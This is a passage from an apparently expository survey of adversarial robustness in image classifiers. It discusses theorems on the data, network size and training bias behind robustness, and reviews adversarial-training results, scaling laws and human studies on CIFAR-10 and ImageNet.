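$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d}.$$

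Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $n$ is now the number of training examples. The vector $\theta$, which the learner does not know, is the average input of class $+1$.

If the noise $\sigma$ is at most of order $d^{1/4}$, a single labelled example is usually enough for 99 per cent clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Robust accuracy takes more. For maximum-norm budgets $\epsilon$ up to 1/4 (and not extremely small), Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed lies in the range

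$$c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d},$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. Above the range, averaging the examples gives 99 per cent robust accuracy. Below it, when the noise is of order $d^{1/4}$, no learning method can be expected to do better than about 50 per cent, which a classifier gets by always giving the same answer.

Take 3,072 dimensions, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and let every entry of $\theta$ be $+1$ or $-1$. Set $\sigma$ to 4.8, so that the noise in each value is almost five times the signal. A learner that averages $n$ examples gets the true weights plus errors of typical size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The attacker can lower the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the sizes of the weights. If $m$ is the average size of a weight, robust accuracy comes to about

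$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,(1-\epsilon m)}{\sigma\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}}\right),$$

and clean accuracy is the same expression with $\epsilon = 0$. With one example, clean accuracy is 99.1 per cent. But the weights are then mostly error, $m$ is 3.9, and a budget of 1/4 removes 98 per cent of the average score. The table also covers a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with $\sigma$ raised to 12.8 so that one example again gives 99.1 per cent clean accuracy.

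| Training examples | Robust accuracy, 3,072 dimensions | Robust accuracy, 150,528 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | below 0.1% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 20% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 54% |
| 14 | above 99.9% | 99% |

The larger task has 49 times as many dimensions and needs seven times as many examples to get past 50 per cent, which matches the square-root growth in the theorem. As in the linear argument, the errors in the weights mostly cancel on clean inputs but add up under attack, and training on more examples shrinks these errors. Unlike in the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, accuracy and robustness don't conflict here, so more data is enough to achieve both.

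The lower bound applies to every learning method because the proof depends only on the information the examples contain about $\theta$. Given the examples, the best estimate of $\theta$ is a shrunken version of their average. If no entry of that estimate exceeds $\epsilon$, an attacker can subtract it from inputs of class $+1$ and add it to inputs of class $-1$. To someone who knows only the examples, both classes then have the same distribution. The attack uses one fixed perturbation per class and works on every model trained on those examples. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the bound also holds without an attacker if a distribution shift moves the class averages by up to $\epsilon$ between training and use.

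However, the proved lower bound is very weak at realistic sizes. With the constants from the proof, a budget of 1/4 and the noise level used above, it requires only about 0.02 of an example in 3,072 dimensions. It rules out learning from a single example only at around 26 million dimensions. The table shows that the effect does occur for a learner that averages, but the gap is between one example and five. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class.

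Photographs also don't follow the normal distributions that the bound assumes. Schmidt and colleagues note that the bound could be avoided if real images have less noise relative to the signal, or if the learner knows something about $\theta$ in advance. The bound covers methods that work for most possible values of $\theta$, whereas a convolutional network already assumes a good deal about images by applying the same small filters everywhere. The paper's experiments give better evidence that the mechanism matters for photographs. An adversarially trained network withstood attacks on nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training images but on only 47 per cent of the test images, although its clean test accuracy was about 87 per cent. This is what one would expect if there were too few training images to determine a robust classifier.

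### What can stand in for labelled data

Schmidt and colleagues' second task weakens the case for data. Each input value is now either $+1$ or $-1$, and the two classes have exactly opposite patterns. Each value matches its class's pattern with probability $1/2 + \tau$. With 3,072 dimensions and $\tau = 0.1$, values match 60 per cent of the time, and a linear classifier trained on one example again reaches almost 99 per cent clean accuracy.

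Under attack, linear classifiers need on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples, much as before. Above a budget of $3\tau$, here 0.3, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one in six, however much data it is trained on. A small change in the network's design, rounding each value to $+1$ or $-1$ first, removes the need for additional data. An attacker with a budget below 1 cannot push any value across zero, so the rounding undoes the attack completely, and one example is enough for robust accuracy too.

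Thresholding should also work on MNIST digits, because they are nearly black and white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a network with fixed thresholding filters, it needed far fewer training digits to become robust. The original network could have learned such filters itself, so the fixed layer only removed the need to learn them. On CIFAR-10, where colours take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference. Nobody has found an equally simple operation that cancels the attack on photographs, so this substitute for data has so far worked only on images of digits.

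Even where robustness needs more examples, the extra ones may not need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) analysed self-training on the task with normal clouds. The learner trains a first classifier on the few labelled examples, uses it to label a larger unlabelled collection, and trains the final classifier on those guesses. They proved that this gives high robust accuracy with only as many true labels as ordinary accuracy requires, though it needs more inputs than robust training with true labels, by a constant factor.

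In the worked case, one labelled example is enough to train a classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time on clean inputs. Its guesses are almost as good as true labels, so five unlabelled inputs are nearly as useful as five labelled ones. This is because a robust classifier has to give stable answers around typical inputs, and unlabelled inputs contain most of the information about where those are.

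Irrelevant inputs greatly increase the amount of data needed, though. Carmon and colleagues also considered a collection in which only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled inputs is relevant to the task. The number of relevant inputs needed then grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$, so the whole collection has to grow by $1/\alpha^2$. If one image in ten is relevant, the developer needs a hundred times as many images as if all of them were. This weakens the hope that any sufficiently large collection of web images will do.

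The theory also leaves out the effect of the training objective, which was decisive on CIFAR-10. In the task with normal clouds, plain averaging becomes robust with enough examples. Carmon and colleagues gave a real network 500,000 additional images with guessed labels and trained it in the ordinary way. Its clean accuracy was 96.4 per cent, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was zero. The same images improved robustness when the final training step also penalised predictions that changed under attack. So a shortage of data may limit robust training, but adding data doesn't make ordinary training robust.

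### The law of robustness

A larger dataset can also overtax a network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered models with $p$ adjustable parameters that fit $n$ noisy training examples in $d$ dimensions. Scale the inputs to a typical length of about 1. Up to constants and logarithms, every such model $f$ that fits the data more closely than the noise warrants has a Lipschitz constant, measured with straight-line distance, of at least

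$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The proof counts functions. The labels are assumed to be coin tosses, and one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is fixed before the data are drawn. By concentration of measure, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the probability that it is high on the positive examples and low on the negative ones is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ bounded parameters contains roughly $e^{p}$ functions that differ noticeably. For one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the data, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the law, that $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$. The argument extends to real labels because their noisy part behaves like coin tosses, and a model whose training error is below the noise level has to fit that part too.

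CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 10 million parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least 3.9. If the output for an image is 1 and the decision changes at 0, a constant of 3.9 guarantees the decision only against perturbations shorter than 0.26 times the length of a typical image. If the same network had to fit ten times as many images, the minimum constant would rise to 12.4 and the guaranteed distance would fall to 0.08. The network would need 100 million parameters to bring the minimum back to 3.9.

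More data without a larger network can make matters worse in this way. But the law only sets a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which more data raises. Trained networks may have constants far above that bound, in which case they can still improve while it rises. The Lipschitz constant is also the steepest slope anywhere, including places where no image lies. Finally, the law applies only to networks that fit the noise in their training data. Bubeck and Sellke note that a developer can avoid it by stopping training once the error falls to the noise level, and that other researchers had already found that early stopping helps in practice.

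A model with enough parameters can fit its training data smoothly, and therefore robustly, but may still be inaccurate on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that puts a small bump around each training example, with a height equal to the label. For $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, it takes $n(d+1)$ parameters and fits every example smoothly, provided the examples are well spread out. But it is useless as a classifier because it outputs zero for nearly every new image.

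The law needs several assumptions, and most of them are doubtful for photographs. The labels must contain noise, because otherwise the family might include a smooth function that gets every label right. The parameters must not be astronomically large. The inputs must come from a concentrated distribution or a mixture of several. The formal theorem also requires a minimum number of examples. If 5 per cent of two-class labels are wrong and the model fits every label, the theorem requires about 1.4 million examples to guarantee anything with 95 per cent confidence, even for a single concentrated distribution. CIFAR-10 has far fewer, so applying the law to it is an extrapolation, although the constants are surely loose.

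*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption that the data are concentrated and obtains a weaker minimum Lipschitz constant, of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, which does not depend on the dimension. Earlier work had already constructed two-layer networks that reach this level, so the weaker bound cannot be improved in general. In the CIFAR-10 example, the minimum size for a Lipschitz constant of 1 falls from about 154 million parameters to about 50,000, which is smaller than almost any network in use. Whether the law constrains real networks therefore depends almost entirely on how concentrated real images are.

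Bubeck and Sellke made what they call a "highly speculative" comparison of the law with experiments. They replaced the number of pixels with an effective dimension, the number of independent ways in which images really vary. For MNIST they took this to be between 15 and 150, so the law requires one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to about 90 per cent at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at three million. The estimate is fairly close to these results, given how many guesses went into it.

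Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of the time had 100 million to one billion, and they suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small. The estimate assumes that ImageNet has an effective dimension in the thousands, but the paper also cites a measurement of about 40. With 14 million images, that gives 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. Bubeck and Sellke explain that the measured figure may be too low for their purpose because a cloud of small diameter behaves as if it had more dimensions. Still, the prediction can change by a factor of a hundred depending on this one uncertain input, so it can't be used to determine whether networks are too small.

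Another problem with applying the law to classifiers is that multiplying all of a network's scores by ten also multiplies its Lipschitz constant by ten, without changing any decision. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the Lipschitz constant with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label, and proves a similar law. If even the best classifier in a family makes some errors, a classifier that fits the training data substantially better than that can have high stability only if the number of parameters is of order $nd$. The proof doesn't require smoothness, so it also covers networks that work with rounded values. The paper also cites a 2025 proof by Das and colleagues that extends the original law to a wider range of loss functions.

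In the basic version of the new law, the inputs form one concentrated cloud. If each class takes up half of the cloud, as in the hemisphere example, the average distance to the boundary is at most of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ for a network of any size. Adding parameters can make the average distance large only if the classes form separate clouds or one class is rare. Von Berg and colleagues say that their framework extends readily to mixtures of such clouds. The mixture version is the relevant one for image classes.

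The experiments by von Berg and colleagues are consistent with the theory but are a weak test of it. They trained networks with four or eight hidden layers and between 128 and 2,048 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, until training accuracy was at least 99 per cent. In wider networks, the decision boundaries were farther from the images on average. Wider networks were also more accurate, so the experiments don't separate the effect of size on robustness from that of accuracy. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 50 per cent. The theorem shows that, under its assumptions, a network must be large to be stable. Whether training a large enough network also makes it stable is an open question. Von Berg and colleagues cite earlier proofs that it does in one simplified kind of regression model and doesn't in another.

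### Robust classifiers that exist but cannot be learned

Even with enough data and a large enough network, training still has to find the right weights. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) argued that this search may be the real obstacle. They showed that, for a broad set of tasks, a modest number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists and computing time is unlimited.

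For a finite list of $N$ candidates, at least one of which makes no errors under attack, one can test every candidate on $n$ examples under every allowed attack and keep one that never fails. A candidate with a robust error above $\eta$ passes every test with probability at most $(1-\eta)^n$, so $n = \ln(N/\delta)/\eta$ examples are enough to keep the probability of choosing such a candidate below $\delta$. But a network with 10 million parameters of 32 bits each has $2^{320{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and for a robust error of 1 per cent the formula gives about 22 billion examples. This is a worst-case bound, and far fewer examples may be enough, but the bound doesn't show that existing datasets are large enough.

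They then constructed a task in which a simple linear classifier is accurate and a few examples contain enough information to determine a robust classifier, but no efficient method that learns about the data only through averages can find the robust one. Ordinary gradient training is roughly a method of this kind. In simplified form, one input value carries a faint signal that reveals the class. Any learner will find this signal, but an attacker can erase it. The evidence that withstands attack lies along a single hidden direction, and both classes look like the same random noise in every other direction. Finding the hidden direction would take an astronomical number of attempts.

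So a fault in learning can persist however much data there is. The construction doesn't show that photographs are like this. People recognize lions by robust features such as shape, and nothing suggests that these features are hidden in a similar way. Adversarial training also makes networks substantially more robust, which would be hard to explain if the robust features of photographs were computationally infeasible to learn. But given the theorem, we can't safely infer that training can find a robust classifier just because one exists.

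A network's size can rule out a robust classifier even with unlimited computing time. A survey by Bastounis and colleagues describes a theorem by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić about networks with a fixed number of layers and fixed layer sizes. For any such architecture, there is a task with well-separated classes on which every accurate network of that architecture is unstable, while some larger network is both accurate and stable. The task with values of $+1$ and $-1$ is a small example, since every linear classifier is fragile when the budget is above 0.3, but a network that first rounds its inputs is not.

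In this theorem, the architecture is fixed first, and the task is then chosen to make it fail. Developers usually start with the task and can choose a larger network, so the theorem doesn't imply that any particular network must fail on photographs.

A related theorem in the same survey covers tasks where the same architecture contains both stable and unstable networks, all with perfect accuracy. A stable and an unstable network can have almost identical weights, because tiny weights can decide a label. Von Berg and colleagues illustrate this with the score $w\tanh(x)$, where setting $w$ to 0.001 or to $-0.001$ gives opposite labels for every input except zero. So neither clean accuracy nor having weights close to those of a network known to be robust guarantees robustness.

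### The bias of gradient training

When an architecture can represent both robust and fragile networks, the training method determines which kind results. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) prove that gradient training can favour the fragile kind. Both papers study two-layer ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With long enough training, these networks approach solutions that classify every training example by a fixed margin with small weights. The preference for small weights comes from gradient descent itself, not from an explicit penalty, and researchers call it implicit bias.

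An example shows how small weights lead to fragility. The data form 100 tight clusters in $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions, with 50 clusters in each class. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt{d}$, about 55, and are at right angles to each other. Two ReLU networks can classify the data.

The first network has two units. One responds to the sum of all 50 positive centres, the other responds to the sum of all 50 negative ones, and the network compares the two responses. It classifies every cluster correctly. But an attacker can subtract a little of each positive centre from a positive input and add a little of each negative one, and all 100 changes push the output towards negative. The decision flips after a step of length $\sqrt{d/100}$, about 5.5.

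The second network has one unit for each cluster, with a threshold that makes the unit output zero until the input is at least halfway aligned with the cluster's centre. Small changes spread over many clusters therefore have no effect, and the network is robust to any change shorter than $\sqrt{d}/2$, about 28.

Each unit's contribution to a network's weight total is the size of its incoming weights times the size of its outgoing weight. To give every cluster centre the same score, the sturdy network needs a total about 14 times that of the fragile one, even without counting the thresholds. A method biased towards small weights is therefore biased towards the fragile network. Vardi and colleagues prove this kind of outcome for networks trained on nearly orthogonal examples, and Frei and colleagues prove it for networks trained on clustered data. In the clustered case, the trained networks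 are also accurate on new examples, so accuracy on clean data does not reveal the fragility.

In this setting, additional examples from the same clusters do not change the fragile network, because it already classifies them correctly. New clusters make it more fragile. With $k$ clusters, a perturbation of size $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to make it misclassify, so quadrupling the number of clusters halves that distance. If a lion at night and a lion in snow were as unrelated as two of these clusters, training the network on more settings would improve its accuracy in those settings but also make it easier to attack. Images of lions have a lot in common, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that varied data can fix failures in new settings while leaving worst-case perturbations as effective as before, or more so.

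Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replied that the result depends on the ReLU. They proved that on clustered data, a two-layer network whose units raise the ReLU's output to a higher power, with a suitable normalisation, becomes both accurate and robust under the same kind of training. The worked case shows why if each unit's response is cubed. A unit that serves 50 clusters matches each of them only weakly, and cubing shrinks weak responses far more than strong ones. Using one unit per cluster now takes about one-seventh of the total weight that two shared units need, so the preference for small weights favours the robust design. Even without thresholds, the shortest step that flips this design's decision is about 39, half the distance between two centres, and no classifier can do better for both classes.

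Data, network size and gradient descent are the same in both cases, and the shape of the activation function decides whether the network is brittle. This is strong evidence that training and design can cause brittleness on their own, but only for these tasks. The theorems cover two-layer networks trained with extremely small steps on clusters or examples that are almost at right angles to each other. Deep networks trained on photographs meet none of these conditions exactly, and nobody has shown that changing the activation function makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier robust.

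Von Berg and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Li and colleagues report that gradient descent favours classifiers that divide the input space into few connected regions. Von Berg and colleagues take this as a sign of larger distances to the boundary, but leave open whether gradient descent favours stable classifiers. The result from Li and colleagues is compatible with the earlier finding on implicit bias, since the fragile network in the worked case also has simple regions, with a boundary that passes close to every cluster.

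## Experiments that add adversarial examples to the training data

Experiments on photographs are less exact than the theorems, but they show how robust real networks become when developers train them on attacked images and then increase the number of images, the size of the network and the computing power. Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, so results from almost ten years can be compared.

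### Robustness without new photographs

A network on RobustBench with standard training correctly classifies 94.78 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, but 0.0 per cent under attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) raised accuracy under attack to almost 50 per cent by training on adversarially altered versions of the same 50,000 photographs.

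They attacked each training image with projected gradient descent, a multi-step gradient attack, starting from a random point inside the budget. With seven steps per image, the network reached 87.3 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 95.2 per cent after ordinary training, and 45.8 per cent robust accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. Training on one-step attacks at this budget left the network defenceless against an attack with more steps, because the one-step attack produces a narrow set of alterations and the network learned to handle only those.

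Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so a stronger attack might have lowered the 45.8 per cent. Madry and colleagues checked this on a handful of images by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each one. The final losses were nearly the same, which led the researchers to conjecture that no gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture has held up well. RobustBench gives a model from the paper 44.04 per cent under AutoAttack. Some published defences have failed such checks, and four entries on the same leaderboard have a robust accuracy below 2 per cent.

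The results also depended on the size of the network. When Madry and colleagues trained very small networks on adversarial images of digits, the networks gave every image the same label, even though networks of that size could learn to classify ordinary digits. Larger networks fitted the adversarial images better. This agrees with the theorems in which a robust classifier needs more parameters than one that is only accurate.

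A new training method, applied to the same photographs, produced the largest single jump in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, from zero to 44 per cent. The photographs already contained enough information for a much more robust classifier than ordinary training finds. These results are hard to explain if the data causes the brittleness, because changing only the training method should then have made little difference.

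### Real and generated images

After that jump, the number of training images limited further progress. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) describe robust overfitting, in which, partway through adversarial training, robust accuracy starts to fall on test images while it keeps rising on training images. The problem disappeared when they added 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, and used guessed labels for them.

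*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) isolates the effect of extra data fairly well by comparing networks of one design trained with and without additional real images. The additional images raised robust accuracy from 57.14 to 65.87 per cent and clean accuracy from 85.29 to 91.10 per cent. Because more data improved both, as it did in the task of Schmidt and colleagues, at least part of the usual trade-off between them comes from a shortage of data.

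Rebuffi and colleagues then tested whether the additional images had to be real. They trained three generators on the CIFAR-10 training images alone and added their output to the training data. The best generator was a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in stages. Its images raised robust accuracy from 57.14 to 63.58 per cent, about three-quarters of the gain that Gowal and colleagues had obtained from real photographs. Combining the generated images with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, raised robust accuracy to 64.20 per cent.

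A generator trained on only 50,000 photographs adds the assumptions built into its design, such as which changes leave an image looking natural, but no new facts about horses or ships. Much of the apparent shortage of data was therefore a failure to extract information already in the existing photographs.

Rebuffi and colleagues suggest why generated images help more than altered copies. They took 10,000 images from each of several sources and used a measure of visual similarity to find the nearest real image to each one. Images made by simple alterations such as CutMix were mostly nearest to training images. Photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images were nearest to training and test images about equally often, so they added examples similar to new images that the training set did not cover.

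Models trained with generated images have since overtaken those trained with real ones at the top of the leaderboard. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) made the largest improvement, using 50 million images from a better diffusion model. The table gives each model's best known robust accuracy, as listed on RobustBench.

| Year | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
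|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2020 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2020 | Real images | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated, better quality | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated, better quality | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The five models from 2020 to 2023 all use the same network design, though their training details differ. The 2023 model used half as many generated images as the last 2021 model and did better, so the quality of the images matters as well as their number.

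Extra training data does not help much unless developers also train the network against attacks. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* showed this earlier for half a million additional photographs. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) gives a larger example. A network trained first on ImageNet-21k, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had 97.88 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, but its accuracy fell close to zero under most attacks.

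As an exception, the paper reports that a classifier built on the internal features of a diffusion model kept 56 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack without adversarial training. Classifiers of this kind were much less accurate than other classifiers on clean images, at 71 to 82 per cent. The defences on RobustBench that collapsed had also looked robust at first, so this classifier would have to be tested against attacks designed for it before the result could count as strong evidence.

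### The record since 2024

The record has not been beaten in two years. In an April 2026 copy of RobustBench, the 2024 model still leads with 73.71 per cent. A variant called MeanSparse scores 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduces that to 73.10 per cent. In *VanillaBench*, published in July, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models for this budget, none from after 2024.

Smaller improvements continue. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used a diffusion model's internal features, as well as its images, to guide the classifier. This raised a mid-sized network's robust accuracy from 67.31 to 67.86 per cent. The best result overall has not improved recently, perhaps because further progress is hard or because few groups want to use so much computing power on a ten-class benchmark.

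Robust models are still somewhat less accurate on clean images than ordinary models. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The ten most robust models average 93.65 per cent accuracy on clean images, only a few points below ordinary networks of their kind. The gap has shrunk as researchers added images and improved training, so the trade-off is not fixed.

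Harder tasks have lower robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the robust models that Bunzel examined average 32 per cent with the same budget. On ImageNet, with half the budget, they average 47 per cent. Developers of ImageNet models increasingly start from a large network that has already learned from unlabelled images, then fine-tune it on attacked ones. The pretraining supplies a better starting point, but the attacked images are still needed. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* found that its extra guidance improved robustness on ImageNet too.

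### A formula for robust accuracy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how much adversarial training could improve with more computing power and data. They did 238 training runs on CIFAR-10. The runs used to derive their prediction formula covered eight networks with 6 to 316 million parameters, 5 to 100 million generated images per run, and seven image sets of different quality. In almost every case, the network saw each image only once, so the runs measured the value of a new image.

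They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance ($F$), which compares the statistics of generated and real images after a trained network has turned both into lists of features. A value of zero means these statistics match. Their worst generator had $F = 35.54$ and their best had $F = 1.65$.

Let $N$ be the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. Their main formula for the loss on attacked test images is

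$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower. Both $B'$ and $E'$ depend on image quality, and with the fitted constants the formula becomes

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

Worse images raise the floor and leave less for additional data to improve. The two exponents are small, so progress is slow: ten times as many images remove only 41 per cent of the second term. (The loss combines performance on clean and attacked images.) To turn it into robust accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their runs:

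$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

The table shows the results of both equations for several cases. The accuracies are for an attack that takes less compute than AutoAttack, and AutoAttack usually gives accuracies about one percentage point lower.

| Parameters | Training images | Image quality | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 100 million | $F = 1.65$ | 71% |
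| 316 million | 1 billion | $F = 1.65$ | 74% |
| 3.16 billion | 1 billion | $F = 1.65$ | 76% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | $F = 1.65$ | 84% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | $F = 0$ | 90% |

Reaching the plateau near 90 per cent therefore requires unlimited images of perfect quality. With the best generator in the study, the formula levels off at about 84 per cent.

The formula was useful within its range and somewhat beyond it. It accurately predicted the loss on two sets of images that Bartoldson and colleagues had kept out of the fit. It also implied that the previous record holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on. They trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images with the same amount of computing power. Its robust accuracy was 71.59 per cent, against 70.69 for the larger network. Another of their networks, trained only on generated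 images, reached 71.7 per cent.

For the record of 73.71 per cent, they trained a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million samples. One in eight of these was a real CIFAR-10 image, and the rest came from 300 million distinct generated images, some of which the network saw twice. For a run of this size on generated images alone, the formula gives 73.6 per cent under the less compute-intensive attack, which is close to the measured result.

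Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because every training step includes an attack. With ten attack steps, a round of training takes about nine times as much. The record run took a little over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That many operations would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. According to the formula, the most efficient use of that much computation would be to train a network with roughly 3 trillion parameters on roughly 45 trillion images. They conclude that progress will need better training algorithms and network designs.

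### What the predicted plateau can show

Bartoldson and colleagues chose to include a constant floor in the formula. Fitting the formula to the runs estimates the floor's value, but a good fit within the tested range is weak evidence that a floor exists far outside it.

Their own alternative formulas show how much the predictions depend on the choice of formula. One is a plain power law in computing power, with no floor on the loss. For images with $F = 1.76$, it predicts a loss of 0.50 (88 per cent accuracy) at $10^{25}$ operations, while the main formula predicts 0.61 (80 per cent). Under the main formula, the loss with those images can't fall below 0.56, however much computing power is used. A third formula, which handles poor images better, also has a floor, but it predicts that accuracy with perfect images levels off at about 87 per cent.

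The conversion from loss to accuracy also adds uncertainty. The straight line gives an accuracy of 100 per cent at a loss of 0.34 and 126 per cent at a loss of zero, so the true relationship must bend somewhere. The largest run used in the fit has a loss of about 0.73, according to the formula. The plateau at 90 per cent comes from extending the line to a loss of 0.48, where nobody has checked it.

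Even if the plateau is correct, it applies only to the conditions the runs shared, which were one family of networks, the same basic training method, 32 by 32 images in ten classes and a single kind of attack. Perfect quality in the formula means an endless supply of images like those in CIFAR-10. It does not cover larger photographs, images of the same things in new settings, or supervision richer than a class label. The plateau is therefore a forecast for more of the same data combined with current adversarial training, which is not enough to support the abstract's statement that perfect robustness is impossible.

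The estimate of the compute needed depends less on whether robust error has a floor. Within the measured range, robust accuracy rises slowly with both images and parameters, and the record run fit that trend. This is good evidence that scaling current methods up by a factor of ten or a hundred will add only a few points of robust accuracy. The evidence about where the increase stops is much weaker.

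### Altered images that people also get wrong

A floor could come from the networks, or from test images that no longer match their labels. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 altered test images, out of 10,000, that their best network misclassified. Three members of their research team and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, named the class of each altered image. The three people also classified the unaltered versions, and their average accuracy was 25 per cent lower on the altered images.

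If people classified all the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46 per cent. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31 per cent.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an altered image valid if at least two of the four participants named its class correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39 per cent of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a dog in an image labelled "horse". The others no longer showed any clear object. Removing the invalid images from the test raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent and the estimate for people to 96.46 per cent.

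This is good evidence that a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes what people see in such small images. It supports the suspicion that part of the remaining failure comes from the definition of robustness. But invalid images account for only 7.3 of the network's 26.3 percentage points of error, or 28 per cent. The other 19 points are real failures, because people can still recognise the class of those images.

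The predicted plateau and the human result are both near 90 per cent, but this agreement is less impressive than it looks. The plateau is for hypothetical future networks, whereas the human study used images made to fool one existing network. Gaziv and colleagues, cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, found that attacks fool people more often when the attacked network is more robust. Attacks on a more robust network would therefore probably produce more invalid images and lower the human figure. The three people tested were also on the research team, and the study did not test them on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly.

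Invalid images could also harm training. Bartoldson and colleagues show one image of a horse that the weaker attack used in training has made look partly like a dog. The network is still trained to call it a horse. If this is common, adversarial training itself introduces some wrong labels, and adding more attacked images would not remove them.

### Robustness to other alterations

Adversarial training protects best against the attacks used in training and only partly against others. Madry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, using attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network resisted smaller changes at least as well, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3. It also kept fairly good accuracy against attacks that instead limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. That test used only one kind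 of gradient attack, so a stronger attack might have found more failures.

Training against larger alterations isn't a simple remedy. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) retrained the same digit classifier with limits on the change to each pixel ranging from 0.1 to 1.0, and found that training no longer succeeded above 0.3. No method could succeed above 0.5, because an attacker could then turn any digit into a uniformly grey image, as Madry and colleagues point out. That argument doesn't apply at 0.4, so the failure there may come from the network or its training.

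A later experiment used alterations that people notice but can easily ignore. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid half-transparent geometric patterns over ImageNet photographs. They fine-tuned three networks on photographs, half of which had such a pattern. This made the networks more robust to patterns with new shapes, but not to patterns in new colours. Six people classified photographs with one of the patterns, without having been trained on it, and scored above 93 per cent at every pattern strength.

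The networks had evidently learned to ignore a certain range of patterns, but had not learned that anything laid over an object is irrelevant to its class. Each new kind of alteration may then need its own training examples. If the possible alterations are endless, this is a serious obstacle to any plan to remove brittleness by adding such examples.

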